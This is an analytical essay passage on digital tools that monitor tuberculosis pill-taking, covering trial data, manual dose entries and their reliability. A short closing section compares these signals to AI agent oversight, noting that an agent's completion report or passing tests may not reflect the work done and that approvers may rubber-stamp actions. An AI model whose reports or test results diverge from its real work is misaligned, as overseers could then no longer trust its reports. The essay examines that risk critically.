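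Average recorded adherence was nevertheless between 80% and 90% in every project. Patients may really have taken their pills about equally often across the projects, with health workers filling in the doses the devices missed, or staff may have tended to fill in records until they looked acceptable.

The entries can mislead researchers too. De Groot and colleagues first found that adherence rose from the first month to the second and then declined, and suggested that patients might need time to get used to the technology. When they removed the manually entered doses, adherence fell steadily from the start.

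### 1.4 million days in five countries

ASCENT has the most detailed data on manual doses. Alacapa and colleagues analysed 1,384,879 treatment days from 9,511 people. Patients sent a signal on 84.1% of days, and health workers entered a manual dose on 11.3%. Another 4.3% of days had no information, and health workers confirmed a missed dose on only 0.29%.

Health workers recorded whether the dose was taken on 160,639 days when no signal had arrived. They marked 156,664 of these doses (97.5%) as taken and the rest as missed. The share marked as taken was similarly high in all five countries, between 95.6% and 100% for each device. For the 51 South Africans with medication labels, health workers marked 1,149 doses as taken and none as missed.

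| Country and device | Digital | Manual | No information | Confirmed missed | Median delay of manual entry | Entered over a week late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, labels | 80.8% | 18.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2 days | 21% |
| Ethiopia, pillbox | 90.5% | 8.6% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 3 days | 30% |
| Tanzania, labels | 83.8% | 14.6% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 3 days | 26% |
| Tanzania, pillbox | 91.1% | 6.6% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 4 days | 32% |
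| South Africa, labels | 62.0% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 0% | 6 days | 47% |
| South Africa, pillbox | 88.2% | 3.9% | 7.9% | under 0.1% | 6 days | 44% |
| Philippines, labels | 69.4% | 22.1% | 7.5% | 1.0% | 9 days | 55% |
| Philippines, pillbox | 82.8% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 12 days | 61% |
| Ukraine, pillbox | 82.0% | 11.8% | 5.8% | 0.4% | 9 days | 52% |

Across all countries, the median delay was four days for labels and six for pillboxes, and 38% of label entries and 45% of pillbox entries were more than a week late. A quarter of the pillbox entries came at least three weeks after the dose. Few people can remember whether they took a pill on a particular day three weeks ago, so an entry made that late probably records a general assurance that the patient has been taking the medicine.

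Delays also matter because a patient who really is missing doses can keep missing them in the meantime. For 18% of label users, staff were more than a week late in explaining at least one run of over seven days without a signal, or never explained it. The figure was 9% for pillbox users and 32% for label users in the Philippines.

In *Process Evaluation of Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Trials of Digital Adherence Technologies*, Madden, Tadesse and colleagues (2025) looked at how staff used the system in these trials, where it did not improve treatment outcomes. In the Philippines, the average clinic logged in on 42% of weekdays and spent four minutes a day on the platform. Tuberculosis staff there had been moved to COVID-19 vaccination, and they had to enter much of the same information in a second system.

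Frequent logins did not guarantee prompt entries, however. Ukrainian clinics logged in on 76% of weekdays, more than anywhere else, but entered over half of their manual doses more than a week late. Russia's invasion had displaced patients and staff. Ethiopian staff were the quickest to enter doses and left fewer than 1% of days unexplained, although their clinics averaged only five and a half minutes a day on the platform. Their record could reflect the most diligent follow-up or the greatest readiness to fill in blanks.

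Alacapa and colleagues treat days without information as a sign that staff were not engaging with the system. That is a reasonable reading, but a blank at least shows that nobody knows what happened. If a programme judges clinics by how few blanks they leave, staff have a reason to enter doses they haven't confirmed.

### Had the patients taken these doses?

Most of these patients had probably taken their pills, since 78% of the Indian patients who had not called were taking theirs. Leddy, Ggita and colleagues interviewed 30 patients, 12 health workers and seven tuberculosis officers in Uganda for *Barriers and Facilitators to Implementing a Digital Adherence Technology* (2023). One woman took her pills on time but could not call until her sister came home with the phone. Another woman's husband took away the phone that a nurse had given her for the calls.

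The 97.5% is also less suspicious than it looks, because staff may have had little reason to confirm missed doses. A Ukrainian health worker asked Madden and colleagues why anyone should have to verify a dose that the program had already recorded as missed. If others felt the same, they would have entered the doses that patients said they had taken and left many of the doses they admitted missing as "no information". In the extreme case where every day without information was a missed dose, patients took 71% of the doses for which no signal arrived, which is not far from the Indian 78%. The 71% counts days and the 78% counts people with a recent dose, but the comparison still shows that a high share of "taken" entries is compatible with honest record-keeping.

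There are also reasons to doubt the corrections. Alacapa and colleagues warn of a "temptation" to enter doses without clear confirmation from the patient, and say that critics have made the same complaint about the calendars in ordinary tuberculosis registers. Some Ugandan health workers told Leddy and colleagues that their coworkers saw the follow-up as extra work, often after hours, and disliked doing it without pay. Entering a dose takes less time than reaching a patient whose phone is switched off, so a health worker can be tempted to skip the check, much as a person who has to approve an AI agent's actions can approve them without examining them.

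Manual doses deserve more suspicion for pillbox users than for label users. When the record of a pillbox opening arrives late, it overwrites the health worker's entry, so the manual doses that remain in the pillbox data are mostly ones that no late record confirmed. A label user's lost text never arrives, so the manual entry stays even if the patient sent one. Some pillbox users will have taken pills they had removed earlier, or had a broken box, but a bad network is a less likely explanation for their manual doses than for those of label users.

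If the platform had kept the overwritten entries, researchers could have partly checked them by counting how often a health worker's "taken" matched an opening whose record arrived later. Alacapa and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

As a rough estimate, suppose that manual doses in ASCENT were wrong as often as they were for the people cleared in India, about 17% of the time. Some 27,000 of them would then be missed doses, nearly seven times the number that staff confirmed. That is only 2% of all treatment days, so average adherence would barely change. But missed doses are unlikely to be spread evenly, and a patient who had stopped taking their medication for two weeks could appear on the calendar as someone with a bad phone signal.

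Neither the Ugandan study nor the ASCENT analysis compared these entries with urine tests, so neither can show how many were wrong. The records also often don't show how staff reached their conclusions. *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data* (2019), which used 99DOTS data to predict who would miss doses, reports that health workers rarely recorded their interventions in the system. The ASCENT platform stored the date of each manual entry, but when an entry was late, Alacapa and colleagues could not tell whether staff had tried for days to reach the patient or had not tried at all.

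## Whether acting on the signals improved treatment

Noticing a missed dose helps a patient only if somebody responds and the response works. Programmes usually respond through differentiated care, in which support rises with the number of doses recorded as missed. Health workers leave patients with good records alone and spend their time on the others. Most large trials have tested the device and this response together.

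*Digital adherence technologies to improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes in China* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) tested a rule with explicit thresholds. Patients used a smart pillbox, and at each monthly visit the doctor could check its record to see how many days it had stayed shut in the past month.

| Days in the past month when the box stayed shut | What the rule required |
|---|---|
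| 20% to 50%, for the first time | Intensive management: a visit from the village doctor every week and from the township doctor every two weeks |
| 20% to 50%, for the second time | DOT by medical staff |
| More than 50%, even once | DOT by medical staff |

In a 30-day month, six unopened days would trigger home visits, and more than 15 would trigger daily observation. The rule is slow, since a patient who stops taking pills the day after a visit can go a month before anyone notices. It also relies on patients coming back to the clinic, so it can do little about those who drop out.

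### Fewer missed doses but the same outcomes

Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 24 Chinese counties and districts to the package or to ordinary care, and later merged two that shared a clinic. All 2,686 patients in the analysis had a box. In the package group, the box sounded an alarm each morning and doctors were supposed to follow the rule. In the comparison group, the box recorded openings silently and doctors couldn't see the record. Of the comparison patients, 68% took their pills unsupervised and 10% took them in front of a health worker.

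The main outcome combined death, treatment failure, dropping out, a switch to drugs for resistant tuberculosis, and recurrence of the disease, all within 18 months of starting treatment. The percentages below are averages across counties and districts.

| | Silent box | Alarm and differentiated care | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses missed, by the box's record | 27% | 11% | 0.43 (0.34 to 0.53) |
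| Months with over 20% of doses missed | 46% | 16% | 0.36 (0.27 to 0.50) |
| Late or missed clinic visits | 51% | 49% | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.08) |
| Any poor outcome within 18 months | 16% | 16% | 1.01 (0.73 to 1.40) |
| Dropped out of treatment | 10% | 9% | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.44) |
| No bacteria visible in sputum after two months | 89% | 89% | 0.99 (0.92 to 1.06) |
| Recurrences per 100 person-years | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.60 (0.75 to 3.42) |

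The boxes recorded 57% fewer missed doses with the package, but the risk of a poor outcome was the same in both groups. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of about a quarter in poor outcomes to an increase of 40%.

A benefit from better pill-taking could have gone unnoticed in this combined measure. Dropouts made up 62% of the poor outcomes, and their number barely changed. Even if better pill-taking had halved all the other poor outcomes, the total would have fallen by only about a fifth, and Liu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a fall of 40%.

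The more specific results are harder to dismiss. Sputum cleared equally often in both groups. Among people who completed treatment successfully, 28 in the package group and 14 in the comparison group had a recurrence. That difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval makes it unlikely that the package halved recurrence.

Perhaps the comparison patients were already taking enough pills. Only 1.9% of successfully treated patients had a recurrence within a year, and Liu and colleagues note that the rate was two to three times as high in the drug trials that Imperial and colleagues pooled. But in those trials, people who missed a tenth or more of their doses did much worse than people who missed none, and judging by their silent boxes, the comparison patients missed over a quarter. Either the regimen tolerates missed doses better than the drug trials suggest, or the comparison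 patients took many pills that their boxes did not record. The Chinese trial may also have missed some recurrences, because staff collected sputum only twice after treatment ended.

### How often staff followed the rule

Based on the record, 196 patients should have moved to intensive management, and clinics reported starting it for 156 of the 190 with data. But these patients did not get more visits. They saw a village or township doctor 1.8 times a month, compared with 2.2 times a month for patients in the package group before any change in management. The rule required about four visits a month from the village doctor alone. Another 100 patients should have switched to DOT, and clinics reported making the switch for 53 of 99 (54%). These shortfalls occurred even though disease-control staff visited every participating area monthly to check that doctors were following the rule.

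The same group's earlier trial, *Effectiveness of Electronic Reminders to Improve Medication Adherence in Tuberculosis Patients*, found an even larger gap. Its 4,173 patients took their drugs every other day. Doctors were advised to arrange regular home visits for patients who missed three to six of the month's 15 doses, and DOT for those who missed seven or more. According to the boxes and pill counts, 40% of the patients whose only reminder was a box alarm should have been moved to home visits or DOT. The information doctors used identified fewer than 6%, and doctors moved only about 4%.

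The trial's rules may explain part of this gap. If a patient reported any problem with the box, the doctor had to ignore its record and rely on a pill count, which usually makes adherence look better. About half of the patients who had boxes with alarms had a problem with them at some point. According to the trial report, doctors may also have largely ignored the electronic data, and the payment of about $0.80 for each extra visit may have been too low.

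Weak follow-up could explain why differentiated care achieved so little, but not why a 57% fall in missed doses had no visible benefit, because that fall happened despite the weak follow-up. It therefore matters whether the boxes measured the fall correctly.

### What the alarm changed

In both Chinese trials, the box was both the reminder being tested and the main measure of whether it worked. An alarm gives patients a reason to keep their pills in the box. A patient with a silent box could take every pill from a drawer instead, and the record would show every dose as missed. Mohamed, Zary and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital adherence technologies on treatment outcomes*, warn that comparisons with silent boxes may be biased for this reason.

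An alarm might also make patients open the box without taking a pill. Liu and colleagues report that "quick openings" were 30% more frequent with alarms (9.0 a month compared with 6.7). They don't define the term, but they say the box recorded openings of more than two seconds, so quick openings may be shorter ones that did not count as doses.

Most of the increase in quick openings among patients with alarms could come from using the box more often, rather than from opening it just to stop the noise. These patients opened their boxes on about 22% more days (144 of 160, compared with 118). Even if every additional quick opening had wrongly counted as a dose, this would explain only about 14 of the 26 fewer doses missed per patient.

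Liu and colleagues consider whether box opening might be a poor measure of pill-taking. In response, they cite a substudy of their earlier trial, probably the one by Huan and colleagues, that compared box openings with urine tests and found high sensitivity and specificity. This is good evidence that box openings usually match doses taken, but it doesn't show that silent boxes are as accurate as alarmed ones. Researchers would have to test urine in both groups to find out. Liu and colleagues suggest that future trials use urine tests to validate the boxes.

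The earlier trial also reported pill counts, which offer another check. "Poor adherence" here means missing at least a fifth of the month's doses.

| Reminder | Months of poor adherence, by box and pill count | Months of poor adherence, by pill count alone | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (silent box) | 29.9% | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Text messages (silent box) | 27.3% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Box alarm | 17.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
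| Box alarm and text messages | 13.9% | 6.4% | 7.6% |

Text messages look almost useless and the alarm looks effective when the measure includes the box's record, but text messages have the best result by pill count alone. If the messages prompted people to take pills that they kept outside their silent boxes, the boxes would not have recorded the improvement.

The pill counts have a problem too, because they partly reflect who dropped out. The researchers counted every dose after a patient dropped out as missed. But when they excluded those doses, the pill-count evidence that reminders helped became stronger for all three kinds of reminder.

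The alarms therefore probably led patients to take more pills, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Without reminders, adherence was poor in 30% of months when the box's record was included and in 9% by pill count alone. The true figure is probably between the two.

### Trials with faster follow-up

Reviewing the record once a month may be too slow, but alarmed boxes with quick follow-up by dedicated staff did not reduce poor outcomes or recurrence in the South African trial that measured stigma. Jennings and colleagues report that research staff monitored the boxes in real time and texted, phoned or visited patients, depending on how often a box stayed shut. *Digital adherence technology to improve medication adherence in tuberculosis patients* (Santosa, Juniarti and colleagues, 2025) reports that 81% of patients with alarmed boxes took at least 80% of their doses, compared with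 51% of those with silent boxes, though these figures again come from the boxes.

The five ASCENT trials also used real-time records, but routine clinic staff did the follow-up. They compared pillboxes and medication labels with standard care, which typically meant DOT at home or in a clinic. *Researchers Unveil Ground-breaking Insights on Digital Technologies in Tuberculosis Care* (2025), a press release from KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation, the Dutch organisation that led the research, gives the results for four countries. The analysis covered 23,483 of the 25,606 people enrolled.

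| Country | Odds ratio for a poor outcome, devices compared with standard care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 1.13 | 0.72 to 1.78 |
| Ukraine | 1.15 | 0.83 to 1.59 |
| South Africa | 1.19 | 0.88 to 1.60 |
| Tanzania | 1.49 | 0.99 to 2.23 |

An odds ratio above 1 means more poor outcomes with the devices. All four odds ratios are above 1, though none of the differences is statistically significant. A simple weighted average of the four is 1.22, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.46. This is weak evidence of harm, because the average was not a planned analysis and about one participant in seven had no defined outcome. But it does make it unlikely that the devices had a substantial benefit that each trial was too small to detect.

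Follow-up in these trials was often slow, as the late entry of manual doses shows. Ethiopia is a better test because its health workers were the quickest to enter doses. The rule there was a phone call after one or two missed doses, a home visit after five in a row, and DOT after more than 14 in a row. The trial followed 3,858 people at 78 health facilities for a year from the start of treatment. Poor outcomes, including recurrence, affected 7.3% of people in standard care, 7.4% of those assigned pillboxes and 7.7% of those assigned labels. The adjusted odds ratios were 1.04 for pillboxes (0.74 to 1.45) and 1.14 for labels (0.83 to 1.61).

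The devices had less to prevent in Ethiopia than in China. The researchers had expected 17% to 20% of people in standard care to have a poor outcome. About half of the poor outcomes that did occur were deaths, and only 16% were people dropping out of treatment.

Deaths were common in the other ASCENT countries too. *Rates and Risk Factors for On‐Treatment Mortality* (Tadesse, Maraba and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,525 deaths among 23,799 patients in the five trials (6%). Mortality was higher among older people and, in the four countries with HIV data, among people with HIV. The researchers suggest that some of the deaths may reflect other underlying causes or a mistaken diagnosis of tuberculosis. Reminders to take tuberculosis drugs can't prevent deaths from other diseases.

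Similar outcomes could still be good news if the devices save patients daily trips to a clinic, and KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation emphasises their lower cost and greater convenience. But the researchers designed the trials to detect an improvement, not to show that the devices are as good as standard care. In Tanzania, the confidence interval includes odds of a poor outcome more than twice those under standard care.

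### The trials that found a benefit

The largest benefit was in a Kenyan trial, published in 2019, of a phone service called Keheala. Patients received daily reminders and weekly motivational messages, and confirmed each dose through a menu on their phone. If they didn't confirm a dose, the research team texted and called them, and the clinic was told about anyone who hadn't responded for more than two days. Liu and colleagues report that the service reduced the risk of a poor outcome by 68% (50% to 79%), entirely because fewer people dropped out. Santosa and colleagues report poor outcomes in 4.4% of patients with the service and 12.8% without it.

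An intervention tested in Tibet also improved outcomes. Wei, Hicks and Zhang (2024), in *Effectiveness of a comprehensive package based on electronic medication monitors*, assigned 278 patients to usual care with a silent box or to a package built around a box with spoken reminders. The package included real-time monitoring, an app for text, audio and video contact with health workers, and free mobile data. Each patient also chose a supporter, often a relative, whom the programme trained to help with the box and the app.

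In the package group, 94% of patients completed treatment successfully, compared with 73% in usual care. Adherence was poor in 10% of treatment months with the package and 37% without it, based on box openings that staff checked against used blister packs. Staff also followed the escalation rule much more reliably than staff in the Chinese trial did. The rule was to switch patients who had trouble with adherence to video observation, and Alacapa and colleagues report that this happened at least 89% of the time.

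Tibet had a lot of room for improvement, since more than a quarter of the patients in usual care did not complete treatment successfully. But room for improvement can't fully explain the differences between the trials' results, because poor outcomes were less common in Kenya's comparison group (12.8%) than in China's (16%). Judging by the South African result, fast follow-up isn't enough to improve outcomes. The trials in Kenya and Tibet both combined monitoring with encouragement and regular personal contact, which may have kept people in treatment whether or not the adherence signals were accurate. Neither trial tested the parts of its intervention separately.

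Both trials also measured "treatment success", which depends heavily on staying in treatment. It includes people who finish the course without a laboratory test showing they are cured, and Liu and colleagues warn that clinics often record completion without good evidence that patients took their pills. Neither trial checked for recurrence, which would have shown whether the additional people who finished treatment stayed well.

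The evidence from Uganda is weaker. Health facilities there switched from standard care to 99DOTS at different times, and *Effectiveness of a digital medication event reminder and monitor device* reports that the odds of treatment success were similar in the full comparison. Success improved only in an analysis restricted to patients treated as planned. This analysis included 97% of patients from the standard-care phase but only 52% from the 99DOTS phase, because the latter had to start using 99DOTS within the first two months. It would leave out someone who died or dropped out before starting 99DOTS, but count a similar patient in standard care as a failure.

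A small trial in Peru has the same problem. Among patients treated as planned, 48 of 49 with a real-time pillbox completed treatment successfully, compared with 45 of 53 without one. This analysis left out four people who had stopped using the pillbox, two of them because staff suspected them of misusing it. With all four included, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A programme can't leave out patients who misuse their pillboxes, who may be the ones who most need help.

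### Urine tests in both groups

The SELFTB trial, which enrolled 114 patients in Addis Ababa, came closest to measuring pill-taking independently. Half took home a 15-day supply of pills in a box with an alarm, while the others were supposed to take each dose in front of a health worker at a clinic. *Effectiveness of a digital medication event reminder and monitor device* reports the results for the first two months of treatment, during which staff tested both groups' urine every 15 days.

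The adherence records were almost identical, at 99.01% with the box and 98.97% with observation. But 11 of the 57 patients under observation had at least one negative urine test, compared with two of the 57 with a box. The clinic's record counted take-home doses as swallowed. If it had counted none of them, adherence in the observed group would be 78%, so missed take-home doses could explain some of the negative tests.

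The timing of the tests could also explain these results. If staff collected urine before patients swallowed that day's pills at the clinic, the last dose would have been about 24 hours earlier, whereas patients with a box may already have taken their morning dose at home. At the false-alarm rate found in Rio de Janeiro, testing 57 people four times each would wrongly flag about 11 of them even if none had missed a dose, and 11 is the number who tested negative.

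Clinical results were good in both groups. Sputum had cleared in all 52 patients tested in the box group and in 98% of the observed group. One patient in the box group had an adverse outcome, a category that includes death and dropping out, and none in the observed group did. The trial suggests that patients can take their pills reliably at home with a box. It doesn't show whether the alarm helped, because everyone who took their pills at home had an alarm.

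### Two meta-analyses, two different answers

Two meta-analyses published in 2025 seem to conflict on how well the devices work. Mohamed and colleagues combined 34 randomised trials and found an odds ratio for treatment success of 1.14 (0.99 to 1.30), a small improvement at best. They rated the evidence as very low certainty, and the pattern of results suggests small studies with disappointing findings may have gone unpublished. Santosa and colleagues combined 19 randomised trials and found an odds ratio for adherence of 2.85 (2.14 to 3.80).

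Santosa and colleagues confuse odds with probability when they interpret their odds ratio of 2.85 to mean that patients with a device were "nearly three times more likely" to adhere. If 60% of patients in standard care adhered, that ratio would mean about 81% of patients with a device did, which is 1.35 times the share in standard care.

It is also unclear what the 2.85 measures, because Santosa and colleagues used cure or completion rates for trials that did not report missed doses. They used treatment outcomes for the Kenyan trial, for example. They also describe the comparison as devices versus DOT, although most comparison patients in the 2023 Chinese trial took their pills alone.

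Many of the trials measured adherence with the device they were testing. In a video study in the United States, staff observed a median of 93% of expected doses by video and 66% in person, but patients may have swallowed many of the unobserved doses. Of the 21 pillbox studies that Mohamed and colleagues reviewed, 15 measured adherence, and 12 of those used the pillbox's own data. Most of the pillbox studies suggested improved adherence. Trials of text messages more often relied on patients' own accounts, and Mohamed and colleagues found no significant improvement when they combined those trials.

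Mohamed and colleagues also found more deaths with the devices across 24 randomised trials (odds ratio 1.34, 1.18 to 1.53), though they consider the certainty of this evidence low. If devices keep more people in treatment, clinics will learn of some deaths that they would otherwise have recorded as dropouts. Some of the calculations ignored that trials had assigned whole clinics rather than individual patients, which can make the confidence interval too narrow. But Mohamed and colleagues raise the possibility that 99DOTS patients received too little supervision and support.

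## How tuberculosis programmes changed their monitoring

India adopted 99DOTS on a large scale before researchers had compared the calls with urine tests. For at least two years, all of the programme's new daily-dose medicine came with 99DOTS, and Cross and colleagues counted over 200,000 enrolled patients by October 2018. They acknowledged a gap between the system's size and the evidence for its benefits. *Impact of the 99DOTS digital adherence technology on tuberculosis treatment outcomes*, a later study from North India, puts the total at over 500,000 people in India and lists deployments in seven other countries.

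Most changes programmes have since made to their devices reduce false alarms, and few make it harder for a patient to send a signal without taking a pill.

### Making it easier to call

Records from Mumbai showed that 11% of the 27,141 patients enrolled for at least 30 days had never called. Among those who had, only 39% had called for at least 80% of their doses, although 87% reached that level once doses that health workers recorded manually were included. Cross and colleagues concluded that 99DOTS could not cover every patient in India, and that programmes would need to offer a choice of monitoring methods.

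The designers also fixed problems with the phone system. At first, patients called and hung up before anyone answered, so the calls were free. Phone companies earned nothing from them, and some blocked the numbers. The designers switched to toll-free calls and negotiated a special rate for calls lasting one second. Some patients still couldn't get through because their prepaid balance was negative, so the designers wrote a two-page troubleshooting guide for counsellors. These changes help patients report pills they have taken, but they don't address false all-clears.

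Retraining staff can also increase calls. At one rural centre for people with both tuberculosis and HIV, the share of doses reported by phone fell from about 75% to 40% over six months, then rose immediately after a retraining session. The designers could not tell whether patients had been skipping pills or only calls. If only calls, the retraining made the record more accurate but did not improve anyone's treatment.

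### What happened to the hidden numbers

99DOTS originally hid a phone number behind the pills, but in the version of 99DOTS Lite described in the ISRCTN registry, the patient makes a daily call to a toll-free number on the medicine container's label. India's National TB Elimination Programme allows both designs. According to its staff training page, *Digital Adherence Monitoring Technologies*, the number is usually behind a perforated flap but may be fixed on the outside of the pack or bottle. The state of Gujarat has moved to the simpler system, and Rathod and Solanki (2025) call the change pragmatic in *From 99DOTS to 99DOTSLite in Gujarat*.

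Cost and supply problems probably explain the change, since they had already led the designers to weaken the hidden-number check twice. Ordinary printing cost 47% as much as the specialised kind but allowed only 50 envelope designs for each medicine, so Cross and colleagues could no longer reliably detect a patient who called the numbers from an old pack.

Patients take between two and five pills a day depending on their weight, so the designers first made four versions of the envelope, each revealing one number a day. Some clinics ran out of the version they needed, which delayed treatment. The designers then replaced all four with a single envelope containing 14 numbers. Heavier patients now uncover two or three numbers a day and can call any of them, which makes a false sequence harder to detect.

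Even the simplified envelopes are a burden to supply. *99dots envelopes*, a sales page from Everwell, the company that grew out of the project, lists them at ₹15 each before tax. Each envelope fits only one manufacturer's version of one drug combination. With 28 pills in a pack, a six-month course needs 13 to 33 envelopes, which cost about ₹195 to ₹495. Staff also have to wrap every pack. A label with a fixed number avoids most of this work.

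A patient can save a fixed number and call it without opening the medicine. The first pilot, in Bangalore in 2013, randomly assigned 20 patients to hidden numbers or a fixed one. Patients reported 92% of doses with hidden numbers and 95% with the fixed number, but at least one person in the fixed-number group admitted calling without having the medicine with them. Patients had a reason to do this, because anyone who reported more than five missed doses in the first month was supposed to lose the option of taking their pills at home.

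One admission doesn't show how common such calls are. In the urine-test study by Thomas and colleagues, some non-adherent people had apparently called despite the hidden numbers. Removing the hidden numbers may therefore make little difference, but that study's accuracy figures can't be assumed to apply to 99DOTS Lite. False alarms may become less common because patients no longer have to find the right number. Patients who had trouble hiding the envelope from their families may also prefer the new version.

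### Switching to pillboxes that transmit their records

NTEP also uses smart pillboxes, which spare patients the daily call but cost much more than paper packaging. In 2019, Cross and colleagues put the price of a conventional pillbox with a mobile connection at $100 or more, although manufacturers were developing cheaper models for tuberculosis programmes.

China is expanding its use of pillboxes nationally, and the boxes will send their records in real time. Real-time records should reduce the gaps that earlier boxes left in the data and let staff see, before the next monthly visit, that a box has gone unopened for several days. They can't show whether a patient who opened the box took a pill.

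Faster data does not ensure that anyone acts on it. In China's earlier reminder trial, doctors rarely moved patients to home visits or observed treatment, even when the medication boxes and pill counts showed that they should. Faster data would help if doctors had failed to act because the information was late or missing, but much less if they distrusted the boxes or lacked time for the visits.

In South Africa, the ASCENT trial dropped medication labels early and continued with pillboxes. Label users had sent signals on far fewer days than pillbox users, so the switch left staff with fewer unexplained days to follow up. But without urine tests, nobody knows whether pillboxes were also better at identifying patients who had stopped taking their pills.

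### Is a daily signal worth collecting?

In a trial in India, researchers randomly assigned each patient to one of three groups. Staff expect to hear from patients daily in two of the groups, each of which uses a different signal, and monthly in the third.

| Group | Expected signal | When staff phone | When staff visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99DOTS Lite | A call every day | After 3 days without a call | After 7 days without a call |
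| Smart pillbox with alarm | An opening every day | After 3 days without an opening | After 7 days without an opening |
| Refill monitoring | A call at each refill, usually monthly | 3 days after a missed refill date | 7 days after a missed refill date |

If a patient stops taking pills and sending signals right after a monthly refill, staff will phone after three days in the first two groups but only after about 33 days in the third. A patient in the refill group who collects the medicine each month without taking it may never trigger a follow-up. But staff in that group have far fewer missing signals to investigate.

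Waiting three days before phoning a patient avoids calls over a single lost signal, but it may not reduce false alarms enough. In the earlier Indian cohort, about four out of five people who had not called for three days were taking their pills. The rule would also have missed 30 of the 67 people with negative urine tests.

The trial's main advantage is that patients in every group have urine tests at random times, so the researchers can compare pill-taking without relying on the devices. The large Chinese trials couldn't do this. The tests are a secondary measure. The main outcome, based on sputum cultures and interviews after six months, combines death, treatment failure, dropping out, a switch to drugs for resistant disease and having no evaluated result.

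Each group has about 360 people. If 15% of the refill group had a poor outcome, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a device's benefit only if the device roughly halved that figure. The trial also excluded people who lacked daily access to a phone or planned to leave the district, so it omits many of the patients who have the most trouble with 99DOTS.

ISRCTN received the registration in August 2026, more than four months after enrolment ended. The registration therefore can't establish that the researchers chose their outcome measures before they had any data. The entry contains no results.

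### Testing urine and sputum

Programmes could catch more false all-clears by testing urine as part of routine care. A planned study of 900 participants (NCT06526221) will examine this approach, including whether tests at scheduled visits give the same results as unannounced ones.

Comparing scheduled clinic tests with unannounced home tests can show whether clinics can rely on the scheduled ones. Unannounced home visits are expensive, and patients already come to the clinic for refills, but they may take a pill beforehand if they expect a test. If scheduled tests miss many of the people whom unannounced tests identify, a clinic could still test a random sample of patients at home. If the results match closely, routine testing becomes much cheaper.

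Goa has added a direct check on whether treatment worked. Health workers used to judge this mainly by looking for bacteria in sputum under a microscope. Since May 2023, they have also sent samples for culture, a more sensitive test in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria. *India TB Report 2024* (2024), from the health ministry's Central TB Division, gives results for 280 patients who had finished treatment for ordinary lung tuberculosis. Seven (2.5%) still had live bacteria, 270 did not, and three samples were contaminated.

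Without the culture, the programme would have recorded those seven people as cured or as having completed treatment. They started treatment again, and because their bacteria were still sensitive to the standard drugs, the programme also offered to measure the drug levels in their bodies. They may have missed doses, or taken every pill but absorbed too little of the drugs. Staff can't tell which from a culture, but they can use it to identify people who need more treatment, regardless of their adherence records. However, the result comes only after six months in which staff could have helped.

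Extending this check to the whole country would require much more laboratory work. Newslaundry's *Four times over target* (2026) reports that India carried out 19.3 million microscope tests for tuberculosis in 2023, compared with 6.83 million of the more sensitive molecular tests.

### Giving more care to the sickest patients

India's current national policy, the Central TB Division's *National Guidance on Differentiated TB Care* (2025), sets the level of care mainly by how ill patients are, whereas some trials increased support when signals were missing. Staff look for danger signs such as severe undernutrition, low blood oxygen and coughing up large amounts of blood. They follow up high-risk patients at least every two weeks for the first two months, and other patients monthly during the intensive phase.

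Most tuberculosis deaths occur within two months of starting treatment. A patient can take every dose and still die of severe disease. Even a device that recorded pill-taking perfectly would not identify that patient, but a clinical examination might.

Staff still have to monitor adherence. The guidance's follow-up chapter relies on field staff, family caregivers, a phone app and daily logs in which patients record their medicine, weight and symptoms. It doesn't mention 99DOTS or smart pillboxes. Patients fill in the logs themselves, so they can hide missed doses. Monthly weight checks provide some independent evidence of recovery, but they don't show which doses a patient has taken.

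A family caregiver may notice missed doses that a phone system can't detect. Under a scheme launched in 2023, staff enrol one caregiver for each patient and contact both every month to check adherence and provide training. The programme also pays treatment supporters ₹1,000 for each patient with ordinary tuberculosis who completes treatment successfully, according to the Central TB Division. The payment may encourage supporters to help, but it also gives them a reason to report that treatment went well.

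Since November 2024, the programme has paid patients ₹1,000 a month for nutrition, in two instalments of ₹3,000. These payments don't depend on daily calls, so they give patients no financial reason to report doses they haven't taken.

The guidance also calls for follow-up visits at the health facility easiest for the patient to reach. This could reduce missed doses directly, since non-adherence in the Indian cohort was much more common among people who spent an hour or more collecting refills.

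The policy will take time to put into practice. In 2023, 17 states and territories were using the new model of care, but staff had done an initial risk assessment for only 16% of the patients diagnosed there (159,907 of 989,588). The Central TB Division's national list of documents, *Guidelines*, still includes the guidance. The 2026 additions to the list cover a patient-sponsorship scheme and a public campaign.

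### Keeping the devices for convenience

Despite the new policy, another training page, NTEP's *99 DOTS and MERM boxes*, still describes 99DOTS as a "pill-in-hand" system for all patients taking daily treatment for ordinary tuberculosis. The underlying software has also become India's official system for managing tuberculosis patients, whether or not they use 99DOTS. Cross and colleagues think this wider role probably matters more than 99DOTS.

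WHO allows programmes to offer digital medication monitors, but its recommendation is conditional and it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. A programme can therefore use them because patients prefer them to daily clinic visits, even if the monitors don't improve treatment outcomes.

In *Patient-centered and technology-enabled strategies to improve tuberculosis treatment adherence*, Muniyandi, Abdul Salam and Nagarajan (2026) also see value in digital tools that save patients and staff time, travel and money, and recommend combining them with counselling and social support. Convenience is a good reason to keep a device, provided staff don't treat a green adherence calendar as proof that the patient is well.

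## The signals used to oversee AI agents and how far they diverge from the work done

An AI agent can spend hours editing files and running commands while the person who set the task sees only its final message and perhaps some test results. That person is in much the same position as a nurse reading a 99DOTS calendar. By analogy, tuberculosis studies suggest which errors to look for, but only studies of agents can show how common those errors are.

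| Tuberculosis treatment | AI agent |
|---|---|
| The patient swallows the pill | The agent does the task as intended |
| The patient calls or texts | The agent reports that it has finished |
| The pillbox records an opening | The log records an action, or the work passes a test |
| A health worker enters a dose by hand | A person approves the agent's action |
| A urine test detects the drug | Somebody independently inspects the result |

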